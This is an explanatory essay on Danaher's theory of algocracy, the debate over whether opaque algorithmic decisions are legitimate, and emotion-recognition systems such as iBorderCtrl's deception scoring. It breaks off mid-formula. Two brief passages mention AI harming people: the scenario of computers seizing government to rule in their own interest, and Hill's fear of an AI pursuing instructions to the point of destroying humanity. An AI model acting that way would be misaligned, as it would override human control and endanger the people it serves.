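# Algocracy: Danaher's account of rule by algorithm and its application to emotion-based assessment

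## What algocracy means and how machines assess emotion

Algocracy is governance in which computer algorithms, step-by-step instructions for turning inputs into an output, structure and limit what people can do. The sociologist A. Aneesh developed the term in the 2000s while researching office work that American companies sent abroad. The philosopher John Danaher brought it into political theory in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that relying heavily on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions because citizens can neither understand those decisions nor take part in them.

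Emotion recognition systems use algorithms to infer a person's emotional state from their face, voice, body signals or text. States and firms have tried these systems in border checks, hiring and staff supervision. Danaher's paper does not discuss emotion recognition, so applying his ideas to it extends his work.

### Markets, bureaucracies and algocracies

Aneesh came to the idea while trying to explain how labour was organised across continents. By the middle of the 2000s India's information technology industry employed over a million people, and many of them worked online for corporations in the United States, processing insurance claims, preparing tax returns, transcribing recordings and writing software. The work did not take place inside a single firm, and no bureaucracy directed it across the two continents. In *Global Labor* (2009) Aneesh concluded that the programs and data servers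 through which the work passed also organised it.

He compared this arrangement with two older ones by what governs each. Prices govern a market, legal-rational rules govern a bureaucracy, and programming governs an algocracy. In a market, for example, a freelance insurance claims clerk takes the files that pay best. In a bureaucracy, a manual forbids her to approve a theft claim without a police report, and her supervisor may reprimand her if she does it anyway. In an algocracy, the "approve" button stays disabled until she uploads the report. She need not know that the rule exists, and she cannot choose to break it and take the consequences.

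Real organisations mix the three. Danaher stresses that algocratic systems can sit inside existing legal bureaucracies, and he mentions a facial recognition system that Massachusetts used to revoke driving licences. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had already described code as a kind of regulatory architecture. Lessig mainly asked who owns and controls that architecture, while Danaher mainly asks how it makes public decisions less transparent.

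Danaher broadly defines an algocracy as a governance system organised around computer algorithms. The algorithms collect, collate and organise the data on which officials would normally base a decision, and they help to process that data and pass it through the system. This structures and constrains how people inside the system interact with one another, the data and the community outside. For example, a program that puts forty names on an inspector's first screen and four thousand on later pages constrains her, even though she can still view the rest. The definition also covers algorithms that force changes in people's physical surroundings, and it applies whether the system runs by itself or under human supervision.

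Danaher uses "algocracy" for something mundane that already exists. He excludes the scenario the word most readily suggests, in which computers seize control of government and rule in their own interest, though he allows that something like it may be possible one day. The ending "-cracy" sounds negative in "bureaucracy" and positive, or at least neutral, in "democracy". He intends the neutral sense because he thinks algocratic systems can have many good qualities.

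Danaher concentrates on data-mining, the search for useful patterns in very large collections of data. The search can be descriptive, such as combing financial records for past fraud, or predictive, such as estimating which offender is most likely to commit another crime. Officials may specify which pattern to look for, or they may let the software find patterns itself, in which case they may act on a connection that nobody chose to look for.

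### Albania's AI minister

The word has since entered public debate in a more dramatic sense. On 11 September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar with the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella was to be responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, which has a long record of corruption in Albania. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

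Two months later, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Andrew Sorota wrote about the appointment in an opinion piece, *This Is No Way to Rule a Country* (The New York Times, 2025). They called Albania the first country to take a real step toward "algocracy", which they defined as government by algorithm. They said Diella would make every decision about which private suppliers the government hires, involving more than $1 billion a year. They objected that algorithms can optimise efficiency but cannot decide between competing values, and that citizens have no one to hold accountable when an algorithm allocates public money without explanation or appeal.

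Diella's actual work has been much more modest. The avatar began as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, and *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that it was technically still a chatbot. An IT expert Shehu interviewed knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. DW noted that the government had given no details of the training data, the code or the human supervision. According to DESIblitz, a web magazine, Diella is meant to help procurement officials draft terms of reference, set eligibility criteria and price ceilings, and check documents. A human expert signs off each task.

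Even that role seems to be mostly in the future. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a government notice from Albania's Media and Information Agency, the economy minister describes bringing AI into procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year. Rama has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work beside Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. In December 2025 a court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of the agency that runs Diella, and the agency was still under investigation over alleged bid-rigging when Diella completed a year in office, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

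Schmidt and Sorota use "algocracy" for the replacement of human deciders by a machine. The phenomenon Danaher describes doesn't require an avatar or a ministerial title, and it was common long before 2025. His examples include software that identifies likely tax evaders. Even if Diella only drafted eligibility criteria for an official to sign, the arrangement would be algocratic in his sense, because the draft would shape which firms could bid and what the official saw. By the same test, a chatbot that directs citizens to the right form is a weak case of algocracy, even if it holds a cabinet post.

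In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Livermore proposed keeping "algocracy" for algorithms that support administration within genuinely human institutions, and using "algoarchy" for systems that have eliminated the places where officials can argue, delay and refuse. In his view, a system would still be an algoarchy even if it had many isolated workers clicking "approve". From here on, this report uses "algocracy" in Danaher's wider sense, which covers both of Livermore's categories.

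### Human involvement and interpretability

Algocratic systems vary in how much people still do, and Danaher describes the range with three labels from the debate about military drones. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon operates without human oversight or any possibility of override.

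He applies the same labels to tax enforcement. Suppose a tax office receives two million returns a year and has the staff to audit ten thousand. Its software compares each return with bank data, card payments and the results of old audits, then scores it for likely evasion. A café owner's return gets one of the high scores.

With a human in the loop, the software selects cases only when an official asks it to. An inspector requests a list of doubtful returns from the restaurant trade, finds the café near the top, reads the file and opens an audit. With a human on the loop, the software continuously sorts new data and issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses without any request, while the inspector watches the queue and stops what looks wrong. In Danaher's version, officials have slightly more to do than the drone analogy suggests, since they carry out what the software issues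 and can choose not to. With humans out of the loop, the software picks the café and sends the owner a summons that no official has reviewed.

These labels describe what an official has the power to do, but not what she is able to judge. Danaher adds the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's distinction between interpretable and non-interpretable systems. A system is interpretable if its grounds can be "reduced to a human language explanation". The tax software would be interpretable if it flagged the café because card payments exceeded declared sales by half. The inspector could check that, and the owner could answer it, perhaps by pointing out that she also takes payments for the bakery next door. A non-interpretable system relies on factors too complex for people to understand. It might combine several hundred variables, such as the hour of each deposit and the age of the coffee machine on the depreciation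 schedule, in a way that nobody could explain.

The inspector may be poorly equipped to second-guess such a score even if nothing can happen without her signature, so having a human in the loop does not guarantee human judgement. Danaher thinks this point is especially important because of the growth of machine learning, in which software derives its own way of making predictions from data. The difficulty of interpreting how such software reaches its predictions is a recognised problem.

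### Hiddenness, opacity and legitimacy

Danaher distinguishes two objections to algocratic systems. The first, the hiddenness concern, is that organisations collect and use data about people covertly and without their consent. It rests on privacy and control over personal information, and it has produced a large literature and a good deal of law. His example is a 2014 judgment in which the European Court of Justice struck down a directive requiring telecoms companies to store customer data for up to two years.

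A system is opaque when people cannot understand the basis of its decisions, which weakens their ability to take part in the procedures that govern them. Danaher observes that even the few writers who had begun to discuss opacity tended to describe it as a privacy problem.

The café example shows that hidden data collection and opaque decisions can occur separately. If the owner knowingly hands over all her records and the office runs them through a model that nobody can explain, the decision is opaque even though she knows what data was collected. If the office secretly buys her card records but applies a simple published rule, such as an audit for anyone with more than €10,000 of undeclared card income, the collection is hidden but the reasoning is clear. In an intermediate case, an agency keeps a simple program secret. The people affected can't learn the reasons for its decisions either,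 but publishing the program would fix that, whereas publishing a model too complex to follow would help little.

Opacity matters to Danaher because it bears on legitimacy, the property a coercive public procedure needs to exercise authority over people rightfully. Tax demands, court judgments and regulations are all backed by force, and philosophers disagree about what entitles an institution to use it.

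Pure instrumentalists judge a procedure's legitimacy only by how well it serves some end, such as less crime or greater well-being. Danaher is not sure that anyone holds this view in its pure form. An instrumentalist would judge the tax software by how much evasion it uncovers and how many honest people it troubles. Pure proceduralists doubt that anyone can know the ideal outcome in advance, so they want procedures to have virtues that do not depend on the outcome. On a view that Danaher associates with Jürgen Habermas, for example, people affected by a decision should be able to understand and contribute to the process. The café owner's inability to understand her score would then count against the system even if she had evaded tax.

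Danaher favours a mixed account, in which both results and procedure count, for two reasons. First, each pure view has odd implications. Caring only about outcomes might mean accepting cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, while caring only about procedure might mean accepting a plainly disastrous decision because everyone had received a respectful hearing. Second, the line between outcome and procedure is blurred. A mistreated witness's suffering could count as a defect of the procedure or as a bad result, and the mixed account does not have to settle which. But the account offers no single scale, so anyone who adopts it must sometimes weigh a gain in accuracy against a loss of participation. Danaher's argument that opaque systems threaten legitimacy starts from that trade-off.

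Danaher's account concerns public bodies with coercive power. A company that screens applicants or grades its staff does not make laws or try cases, so extending the charge of illegitimacy to its software requires a further argument about private power.

### How an emotion recognition system works

An emotion recognition system is a data-mining system with an unusual target, people's emotions. It works in stages. To illustrate them, suppose the tax office in the earlier example also interviews the café owner by video and runs software on the recording.

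The process begins with a signal, here the video image and the sound of her voice. Other systems use a wristband that measures heart rate and sweat, or written text such as messages and posts. European law defines emotion recognition more narrowly, tying it to biometric data, which excludes the content of written text.

The software extracts measurements called features from the signal. It finds the face in each frame and locates points on the brows, eyelids and lips. It may then convert their movements into a standard vocabulary of facial actions, such as "brow lowerer" or "lip corner puller". It also measures pitch, loudness, speed and the length of pauses in the sound. Engineers chose these features by hand in older systems. Neural networks commonly learn their own features from the raw pixels or sound, which often improves the match with the labels but makes the result harder to interpret.

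The software next compares the café owner's face with labelled examples. Before the tax office bought the product, its developers assembled thousands of recordings, each labelled with an emotion word. They sometimes asked actors to perform fear or joy, and sometimes paid people to watch a clip and name what they saw. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. The model then classifies the face by its statistical resemblance to the faces in the recordings. The labels describe a performance or an onlooker's impression, and seldom what the person in the clip felt, which the developers usually had no way of knowing.

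The output is a label or a set of scores. For one stretch of an interview, the software might return fear 0.58, surprise 0.22 and neutral 0.20. At best, if the developers have calibrated the model well, 0.58 is the chance that their labellers would have chosen the word "fear", not the chance that the person is afraid. Some products instead place the person on scales, commonly from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. Software for text may look for an attitude, such as hostility, rather than an emotion.

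Finally, someone or something acts on the output. The tax office might have a rule that sends a file to the fraud team if the fear score is above 0.5 during questions about income. This turns a statement about her emotion into a judgement that she is a suspect, which is an emotion-based assessment. The step depends on a further premise, that people who look frightened when asked about their income are more likely to be hiding some. Even if the software has read her fear correctly, that premise could be false, and she may only be afraid of the tax office.

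Danaher's distinctions also fit this case, though he does not apply them to it himself. An official may review each score, supervise a stream of them or play no part. The assessment is hidden if the café owner does not know that software is analysing her face, and opaque if she cannot learn which change in her brow or voice raised the score.

Psychologists also disagree about whether a face carries the information such software tries to extract. Paul Ekman and other basic emotion theorists hold that all humans share a small set of emotions, including anger, fear and happiness, each with a characteristic expression that people recognise across cultures. Lisa Feldman Barrett and other constructionists hold that the brain makes each emotion from bodily sensation, learned concepts and the situation, so the same scowl may accompany anger in one person and concentration in another.

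## Danaher's argument that algorithmic rule threatens legitimacy

Danaher's objection to algocracy starts from the case in which algorithms decide better than people do. He argues that citizens may still lose something by deferring to them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it. Danaher, by contrast, modelled his argument on the political philosopher David Estlund's argument about rule by experts.

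### Estlund's argument about epistocracy

Epistocracy is rule by those who know more. Estlund wanted to show people who judge political procedures mainly by their results that they might have to accept it. Danaher sets out the reasoning in four steps:

1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, by which we ought to judge the legitimacy of public decision-making.
2. In any society, some people have better knowledge of those outcomes than others.
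3. If there are such people, decision-making procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. So, in any society, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate if a knowledgeable elite holds the authority.

Suppose a town must decide where to build flood walls. Fewer flooded homes would be a good outcome however the town decided, and hydrologists know better than most residents which walls will hold. By this reasoning, the town should let the hydrologists decide, and whenever some other group knows more about a question, it should let that group decide.

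The argument depends mostly on the third step, which turns knowledge into authority. This step works only if outcomes are all that matter. Someone who also cares about procedure can agree that the hydrologists would choose better walls and still deny that their choice would be more legitimate. Danaher takes that mixed view, so he doesn't have to accept the conclusion. Estlund also rejects it, because he thinks a legitimate procedure must be justifiable to people by reasons they can access and understand, and rule by experts may not meet that condition.

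Danaher describes several ways in which the public could be unable to understand the basis for experts' judgments. Experts may know things they cannot explain, like a doctor who recognises a disease on sight. They may know their reasons but be unable to explain them to the public. Or their superiority may rest on circumstances they cannot fully describe, in which case the public may go on deferring to them long after everyone has forgotten why.

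Estlund had in mind a stable group of generally superior people who would hold power over everything. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, another political philosopher, objected that epistocracy is broader, because a group may know better only on a few questions, only for a while, or only when its members act together. Danaher's example of collective superiority is Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in probability. If each member of a group has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the members decide independently, the majority in a group of three will be right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. Nobody in the group is an expert, and the group may have no shared reason to offer for its answer. On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, a democracy becomes an epistocracy when it favours some set of deciders because they are more likely to be right.

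Danaher needs this broader definition because a tax program does only one job and is not a class of wise people. But if a tax office prefers the program's judgement because it detects evasion better than inspectors do, the office is favouring it for the same kind of reason that someone might favour rule by the wise.

Danaher leaves out another of Estlund's arguments, that people could reasonably reject rule by an elite because they suspect its motives or biases, because he thinks it applies only to a stable ruling group. The argument may apply more widely than that. Someone who suspects that a program is biased against her neighbourhood has a similar complaint, even if the program only scores tax returns.

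### From experts to algorithms

Danaher's own argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
- Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
- Reliance on algocratic systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher calls algocracy a threat partly because he expects it to develop slowly. Officials first adopt an easily understood system because it is faster or more accurate than they are. They then replace it with a better one that is harder to understand, and connect that one to other systems. Each step may be sensible. Danaher borrows the phrase "invisible barbed wire" from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who imagined people letting their phones warn them off unhealthy or unwise choices without needing to know why those choices were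 bad.

Danaher's main illustration is a warehouse. People have traditionally stocked warehouses by grouping similar things, such as books or furniture, and then dividing each group by genre or alphabet. Anyone who learns the scheme can find a book. In some of its large warehouses, Amazon adopted a method called chaotic storage. Each incoming item gets a barcode, and an algorithm assigns it to any shelf with room, so unrelated items may sit side by side. When an order comes in, an algorithm plots a route through the shelves for the worker collecting it. The method apparently wastes less and moves stock faster.

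Amazon's workers understand this system's purpose and may well approve of it. But none of them could keep track of all the barcodes and free shelves, so they cannot find their way around the building without the software. Danaher says they are "on the loop" in a space that algorithms have organised.

The example shows that people can become dependent on a system without anyone deceiving them or ordering them to obey it. It is less convincing as an example of opacity. The storage rule is simple, and a worker who asked why the kettle was on that shelf could be given the complete reason, that the shelf had room. There are just too many records for a person to keep track of. With a non-interpretable tax model, nobody may be able to explain why it picked a particular person, even after looking up her record.

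A warehouse also lacks most of what makes public decisions difficult. Everyone involved agrees on what the system is for, the company can measure whether it works, and a misplaced item only delays a parcel. Tax authorities and courts coerce people who often disagree about what those institutions should achieve. Because Danaher defines legitimacy as a property of coercive public procedures, Amazon's warehouse system cannot lose it. He presents the step from warehouses to government as a belief about what could happen on a larger and more harmful scale, and the warehouse offers little evidence for that belief.

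A ruling on an actual government system provides better evidence. The District Court of The Hague held that a Dutch framework for detecting welfare fraud by algorithm violated the right to private life because its interference with that right was not transparent or foreseeable enough. *The contractual vacuum*, a paper on how public bodies buy AI, treats the judgment as proof that opacity can make a system unlawful. The court relied on privacy law, whereas Danaher wants to keep opacity and privacy separate. The paper also stresses what the state kept hidden from citizens and courts, so the case supports Danaher's worry about secrecy more than his worry about systems too complex for anyone to understand.

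### How much citizens need to understand

Danaher thinks that a state which respects its citizens as moral equals cannot force decisions on them merely because its system tends to produce good results. Citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind those results, though he does not ask them to follow every detail. Amazon's workers know roughly what the storage system does, but a similarly rough explanation, such as that the tax office's software looks for likely evaders, would not be enough for taxpayers.

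Danaher never says exactly how much detail is enough. A statement of the software's purpose would give the café owner too little, and a full list of weighted variables would give her too much. He probably has in mind something like the mismatch between her card payments and her declared sales, which she could dispute.

Governments could try to use only systems that give explanations like that. Danaher thinks this is possible in principle but exceptionally difficult because of secrecy, machine learning and layered code.

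Companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets, and agencies keep theirs secret so that people cannot game them. Legislators could change the relevant laws, but powerful interests would oppose them. With machine learning, even the developers often cannot tell why the software produced a particular output. Researchers have developed more interpretable methods, but these seem to involve trade-offs. Danaher adds that "interpretable" in this field tends to mean interpretable to trained colleagues, which does not satisfy a political requirement. Programmers also build new algorithms on top of older ones that other teams wrote. The output comes from the interaction of all of them, and understanding the whole would take a great deal of time even for someone with the ability.

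How opaque an algorithmic decision system is depends partly on the choice of model. In reply to Danaher, *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* notes that many systems use simpler models such as decision trees, which reach a result through a series of questions that a person can follow. It also suggests that people may overestimate the opacity of complex models, since there are promising ways to explain their individual outputs.

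The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), is more doubtful about such explanations. Many popular techniques train a second, simpler model to imitate the opaque one, then identify which factors mattered in the imitation. The match is never perfect, so someone has to decide which parts to get right. Most citizens cannot judge that work, and officials often cannot either, so both depend on experts, who frequently work for the company that built the system. This is a practical issue for governments, as 45% of the 142 US federal agencies in a survey Pamuk cites had experimented with machine learning.

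Pamuk also points out that an explanation can be clear and still make no sense to the person who receives it. Suppose parents are told that a child protection system rated their family as high-risk because of their postcode and shopping habits. They know what produced the score, but not why shopping habits should count against them. Pamuk does not discuss emotion recognition, but the same could happen with a fear score. A traveller might learn that her lowered brow increased her score and still not know what her brow has to do with her right to enter the country.

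Pamuk would have officials justify the system as a whole instead. They would have to defend its purpose, what they set it to optimise, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across the population. Citizens could argue about these without studying the model. This would help the café owner less if she wants to know why the system picked her.

### Whether the programmers are the real rulers

Danaher also considers the possibility that the algorithms aren't ruling anyone, and that the threat to legitimacy comes from the people who commission and build them. Managers who wanted efficiency commissioned Amazon's system, and engineers built it. In government, politicians would write a specification and programmers would turn it into code.

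Danaher replies that a system may develop beyond what even its makers understand. If the programmers do remain in control, he says, that only replaces the threat of algocracy with the threat of epistocracy.

That second reply is quite a large concession, because if identifiable people are in control, voters, courts and regulators already have some ways of dealing with them. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives an example of how much power such people can have. COMPAS, a program owned by the company Northpointe, informs decisions about detaining defendants before trial in the United States. In the past, nobody could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once without going through legislatures or courts. Northpointe's chief executive could now do so by telling the engineers to use one definition of fairness rather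 than another.

Even so, it may be hard to find the person responsible for a given decision. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning that software passes through "many hands", so many people share responsibility for it that nobody seems responsible. She added that people tend to blame the computer, and that developers refuse to answer for their products. A chief executive can therefore greatly influence thousands of decisions even though neither she nor her programmers could explain any one of them. Danaher's two replies may both be true of the same system.

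### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) raises a more basic challenge to the premise that legitimate procedures must be comprehensible. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to further wrongs, in which rulers violate their obligations to the public and the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that standards of legitimacy developed for human government do not apply to them with quite the same force. On his view, anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a different reason for saying so, though he does not infer that it would be legitimate.

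The first half of this is plausible. If a licensing officer refuses a permit and conceals her reasons, the concealment seems bad largely because it denies the applicant a fair appeal and would hide any bribe she took. A program that returns "refused" has no duty to give reasons and cannot take bribes.

But in the systems Danaher describes, a public body is using the program. The tax office owes the café owner a fair procedure whether an inspector or a model selects her return, and buying software does not remove that duty. Volkov's argument is therefore stronger against an imagined government in which the algorithm itself holds power than against the ordinary kind of algocracy that Danaher says concerns him. For the ordinary kind, Volkov's argument suggests that it would be useful to identify the duty officials breach when they use a system they cannot explain.

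### Lazar on why the powerful owe explanations

Lazar tries to identify that duty. He defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. For such power to be permissible, the powerful must generally use it for good ends, follow proper procedures, which Lazar calls legitimacy, and have a right to the power, which he calls authority. His "legitimacy" is narrower than Danaher's, which covers both procedures and authority.

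Lazar argues that both depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether the powerful are meeting these standards. One reason is that people cannot hold anyone to a rule if they cannot tell whether she is following it. Another reason concerns equality. Limits on the powerful give citizens some power over them, which restores a degree of equality. Lazar thinks equality depends partly on how people understand their relations with one another, so an official who treats everyone equally but in complete secrecy has not given them equal standing.

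Lazar illustrates his argument about authority with a town that decides to appoint 1,000 special constables to fine people for dropping litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up a wrapper that you did not drop. If she had authority, her order would give you some reason to obey, but you cannot tell whether she does. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed because it acted in secret.

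This account helps answer the question Danaher left open of how much explanation is enough. Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the individual a decision affects. They therefore don't have to explain every decision to everyone, but they must be able to explain the decision system to a reasonably competent citizen, including which rules it applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, and who authorised it. When secrecy is necessary, for example to stop people from gaming the system, they can explain it privately to the public's representatives. That weakens one of Danaher's obstacles, since a tax agency can explain its methods to parliament without revealing them to tax evaders.

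Australia's "Robodebt" scandal shows what such an explanation can uncover. An automated system sent thousands of debt notices for supposedly overpaid benefits, and its errors fell most heavily on those who could least afford them. A class action revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight in which she was claiming. The government had no right to apply this rule. To expose the problem, people needed to know which simple rule the government was using, not how a neural network worked.

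Lazar also responds to the view that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors can explain. He replies that in medicine, trials can show that the treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. These conditions often fail when governments use algorithms to judge people. Sometimes the decision itself makes the prediction impossible to check. If a court detains a defendant, nobody can find out whether he would have committed a crime on release.

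Lazar adds that understanding has a value of its own. Someone who made every decision by horoscope might live very well, but she would be less self-determining than someone who made the same choices and knew why they were good. He believes this holds for communities too. The comparison is less persuasive for routine matters, since few people would feel less free because they couldn't explain how the city times its traffic lights. Lazar accepts that legitimacy and authority come in degrees, and that a sufficiently important goal can sometimes justify doing without them.

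*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also makes explanation a condition of legitimacy, on a par with accuracy and safety. It holds that legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to power can recognise it as rightfully exercised. A government could exploit this standard, because people may accept a decision after hearing a reassuring but false explanation. Lazar's version guards against this better because he requires justified understanding, not merely the feeling of understanding.

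### Chomanski on the cost of understanding

Even an honest and intelligible explanation takes effort to follow, and some people can make that effort more easily than others. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski (2022) discusses this inequality in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*. He first weakens Danaher's premise that there is no legitimacy without comprehension and informed participation, proposing instead that their absence is a prima facie reason to think legitimacy is diminished. This version allows for degrees of legitimacy, leaves governments with the burden of justifying the systems they use, and fits Danaher's cautious conclusion better.

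Chomanski then asks what counts as comprehensible. Some models may be beyond anyone's understanding. Others are opaque only to people who cannot read code, and a government could claim that these are open to everyone, since anyone may learn to read it. He answers with the example of a city whose charter requires a public consultation before any change in the law. The council advertises the meeting widely and admits everybody, but holds it in a place that can be reached only by helicopter, so almost no residents can attend in practice. Chomanski thinks the need for technical knowledge is a similar barrier.

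People also need a reason to learn about algorithms. One vote rarely changes anything, so it is generally rational for voters not to spend months studying policy or algorithms. When some cities introduced mapping software to involve residents in planning, participation did not rise, probably because learning to use it took more effort than people could expect it to be worth. The incentive is even weaker when a system affects only a few people. Most voters, for example, never expect an algorithm to assess them for child abuse or pre-trial detention.

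The loss of legitimacy is troubling for social justice because it is greatest in decisions about the people who are already worst off. Marginalised groups are more often the targets of algorithmic systems and are less likely to have the money and time to learn how they work. Chomanski considers teaching the affected groups, but he doubts that schooling would reliably give them the skills, and a majority with a shared bias could still outvote them. He is also not satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which show a person what change in the inputs would have changed the decision, such as a higher income for someone refused a loan. She would still need some technical skill to know whether the explanation was accurate.

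This strengthens Danaher's case, but Chomanski then argues against it with a series of stories about Queen Oona, who judges criminal trials. An ideal Oona weighs the evidence carefully and explains her reasons accurately. A realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or when her polo team has unexpectedly lost, and she wants to please the nobles. Chomanski gives the realistic Oona an adviser, a sage who tells her how likely the defendant is to be guilty but never explains why. Independent auditors find that her verdicts become more accurate, so Chomanski thinks we should welcome the sage.

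In one continuation, Oona gradually acquires a skill that she cannot put into words, and her accuracy improves again. In another, she reaches the same accuracy without that skill by deferring to the sage whenever they disagree. She cannot fully explain her verdicts in either case. Chomanski argues that if we would accept her reliance on the skill, we should accept her deference too, and by analogy we should sometimes accept officials who defer to an opaque algorithm. He cites research in which statistical tools predicted better than professionals, even those who had the tools to help them. The evidence on particular products is more mixed. One study found COMPAS no more accurate than a sample of people without expertise, but later researchers found that the software regained its advantage when they changed the experimental setup.

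Danaher suggests reconciling the two halves of his paper by comparing algocracy with government as it actually works. Voters already know very little about how governments reach decisions, so they may have little to lose from algocracy, and we should look at whether it improves outcomes.

The stories are less helpful on legitimacy than on accuracy. Oona is a monarch, and her subjects have no part in any version of the procedure, so comparing the versions cannot show what citizens who do have a part would lose. The stories also include auditors who can tell which verdicts were correct, and real courts rarely have such auditors. Voters who choose not to learn how a decision was made are still better off than voters who cannot, because if the information exists, a journalist or an opposition politician can study it for them, as the lawyers in the Robodebt case did.

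Chomanski says that his conclusion agrees with Danaher's considered view, and he quotes Danaher's remark that we would often be well advised to defer to an algocratic system. But Danaher qualifies the remark with "if we want to achieve better outcomes", and he adds that we must balance such gains against the loss of comprehension and participation.

### Whether human officials are any less opaque

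Chomanski argues in part that human judges do not really provide the transparency that critics demand of machines. In one study he cites, judges setting bail said they weighed many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, turn this into a general charge of double standards. People who assess borrowers or offenders rely heavily on hunches, and a well-groomed applicant may get a loan more easily than a scruffy one. People asked to explain a decision often invent reasons without realising it. The brain, too, is largely a black box. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they think it should resemble the explanations people give one another, which refer to aims and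 beliefs. A judge explains a ruling without describing her neurons, and they see no reason to demand that level of detail from software.

The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI can be as transparent as people are, but he denies that this settles the matter, because the two may be opaque in different ways. Human thought evolved slowly and is broadly similar from one person to the next, so we know roughly what to expect even when we can't see how it works. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for different purposes. Hill mentions the fear that an AI might pursue its instructions to the point of destroying humanity. He also raises the more ordinary worry that an opaque system may discriminate in new ways that people don't know to look for, whereas human racism is fairly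 predictable. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

Hill's reply gives a good reason to test AI more thoroughly than people. It helps Danaher less because it concerns danger, not legitimacy. Hill allows that the difference might disappear if an AI system were as stable and predictable as humans, but Danaher would still object to a predictable system that citizens could not understand.

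Lazar has the best reply for Danaher's purposes. Citizens need to know what procedure an official followed, what evidence and rationale she relied on, whether she treated like cases alike, and whether she had the authority to decide, but they don't need access to her private thoughts. An institution can answer these questions even if the official is mistaken about her own motives. If a judge ruled as she did because she was hungry, an appeal court can still use the written record to check whether the evidence supports her ruling. Lazar thinks the same kind of explanation is technically possible for algorithmic decisions, so he is holding officials and algorithms to the same standard.

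Officials also work with colleagues, who may object to an inspector's hidden prejudice. Livermore argues in The Regulatory Review that a liberal state depends on officials' capacity to resist from within. If every office uses the same model, a prejudice hidden in the model may go unchallenged.

If Lazar is right that procedural explanations are sufficient, a public body could use a model whose inner workings nobody understands and still keep much of its legitimacy, provided it could account for the rules, the evidence and the people responsible. Danaher's argument would then apply most strongly to bodies that cannot or will not give such an account, and less to machine learning as such. However, the more a decision depends on patterns that nobody can put into words, the harder it becomes to say what rule the system is applying.

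Danaher considers several responses to the threat. People could resist algocratic systems by blocking or dismantling them, but he thinks this would often be impractical and would sacrifice real benefits. They could instead accommodate the systems through human review, biomedical enhancement of people's ability to understand, sousveillance (ordinary people recording the authorities), or partnerships between individuals and their own algorithms.

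## Emotion screening by the state: iBorderCtrl and Vibraimage

iBorderCtrl, short for Intelligent Portable Border Control System, was a research project on an automated border interview that scored travellers for deception. It ran from September 2016 to August 2019. According to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*, the European Union paid its entire cost of about €4.5 million. The partners included Manchester Metropolitan University, several technology companies, and police or border forces from Hungary, Latvia and Poland.

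Danaher built his argument around systems that decide better than people do. But it is doubtful that iBorderCtrl's lie detector could work at all. The same is true of Vibraimage, a Russian system that security staff have used at Olympic Games and airports.

### The automated interview

The designers wanted to move much of the questioning to the traveller's home. Before her trip, a visitor from outside the EU would upload her documents and answer questions from an animated border guard while her webcam filmed her. She would then receive a QR code. At the border, a guard would scan the code, check her fingerprints and face, and see a risk score on a tablet. The guard would then decide whether to question her further, which made this a human-in-the-loop system in Danaher's terms.

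The lie detector was one module among several, and its developers based it on an older patented program called Silent Talker. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe how it worked. Small neural networks found the head and eyes in each video frame and determined their state, for example whether the left eye was open, half closed or closed. The software followed 38 such "channels" and summarised how they changed during each second. Another network then gave that second a score, *d*, between −1 for truthful and +1 for deceptive. The score for a whole answer was the average over its *n* usable seconds:

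D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

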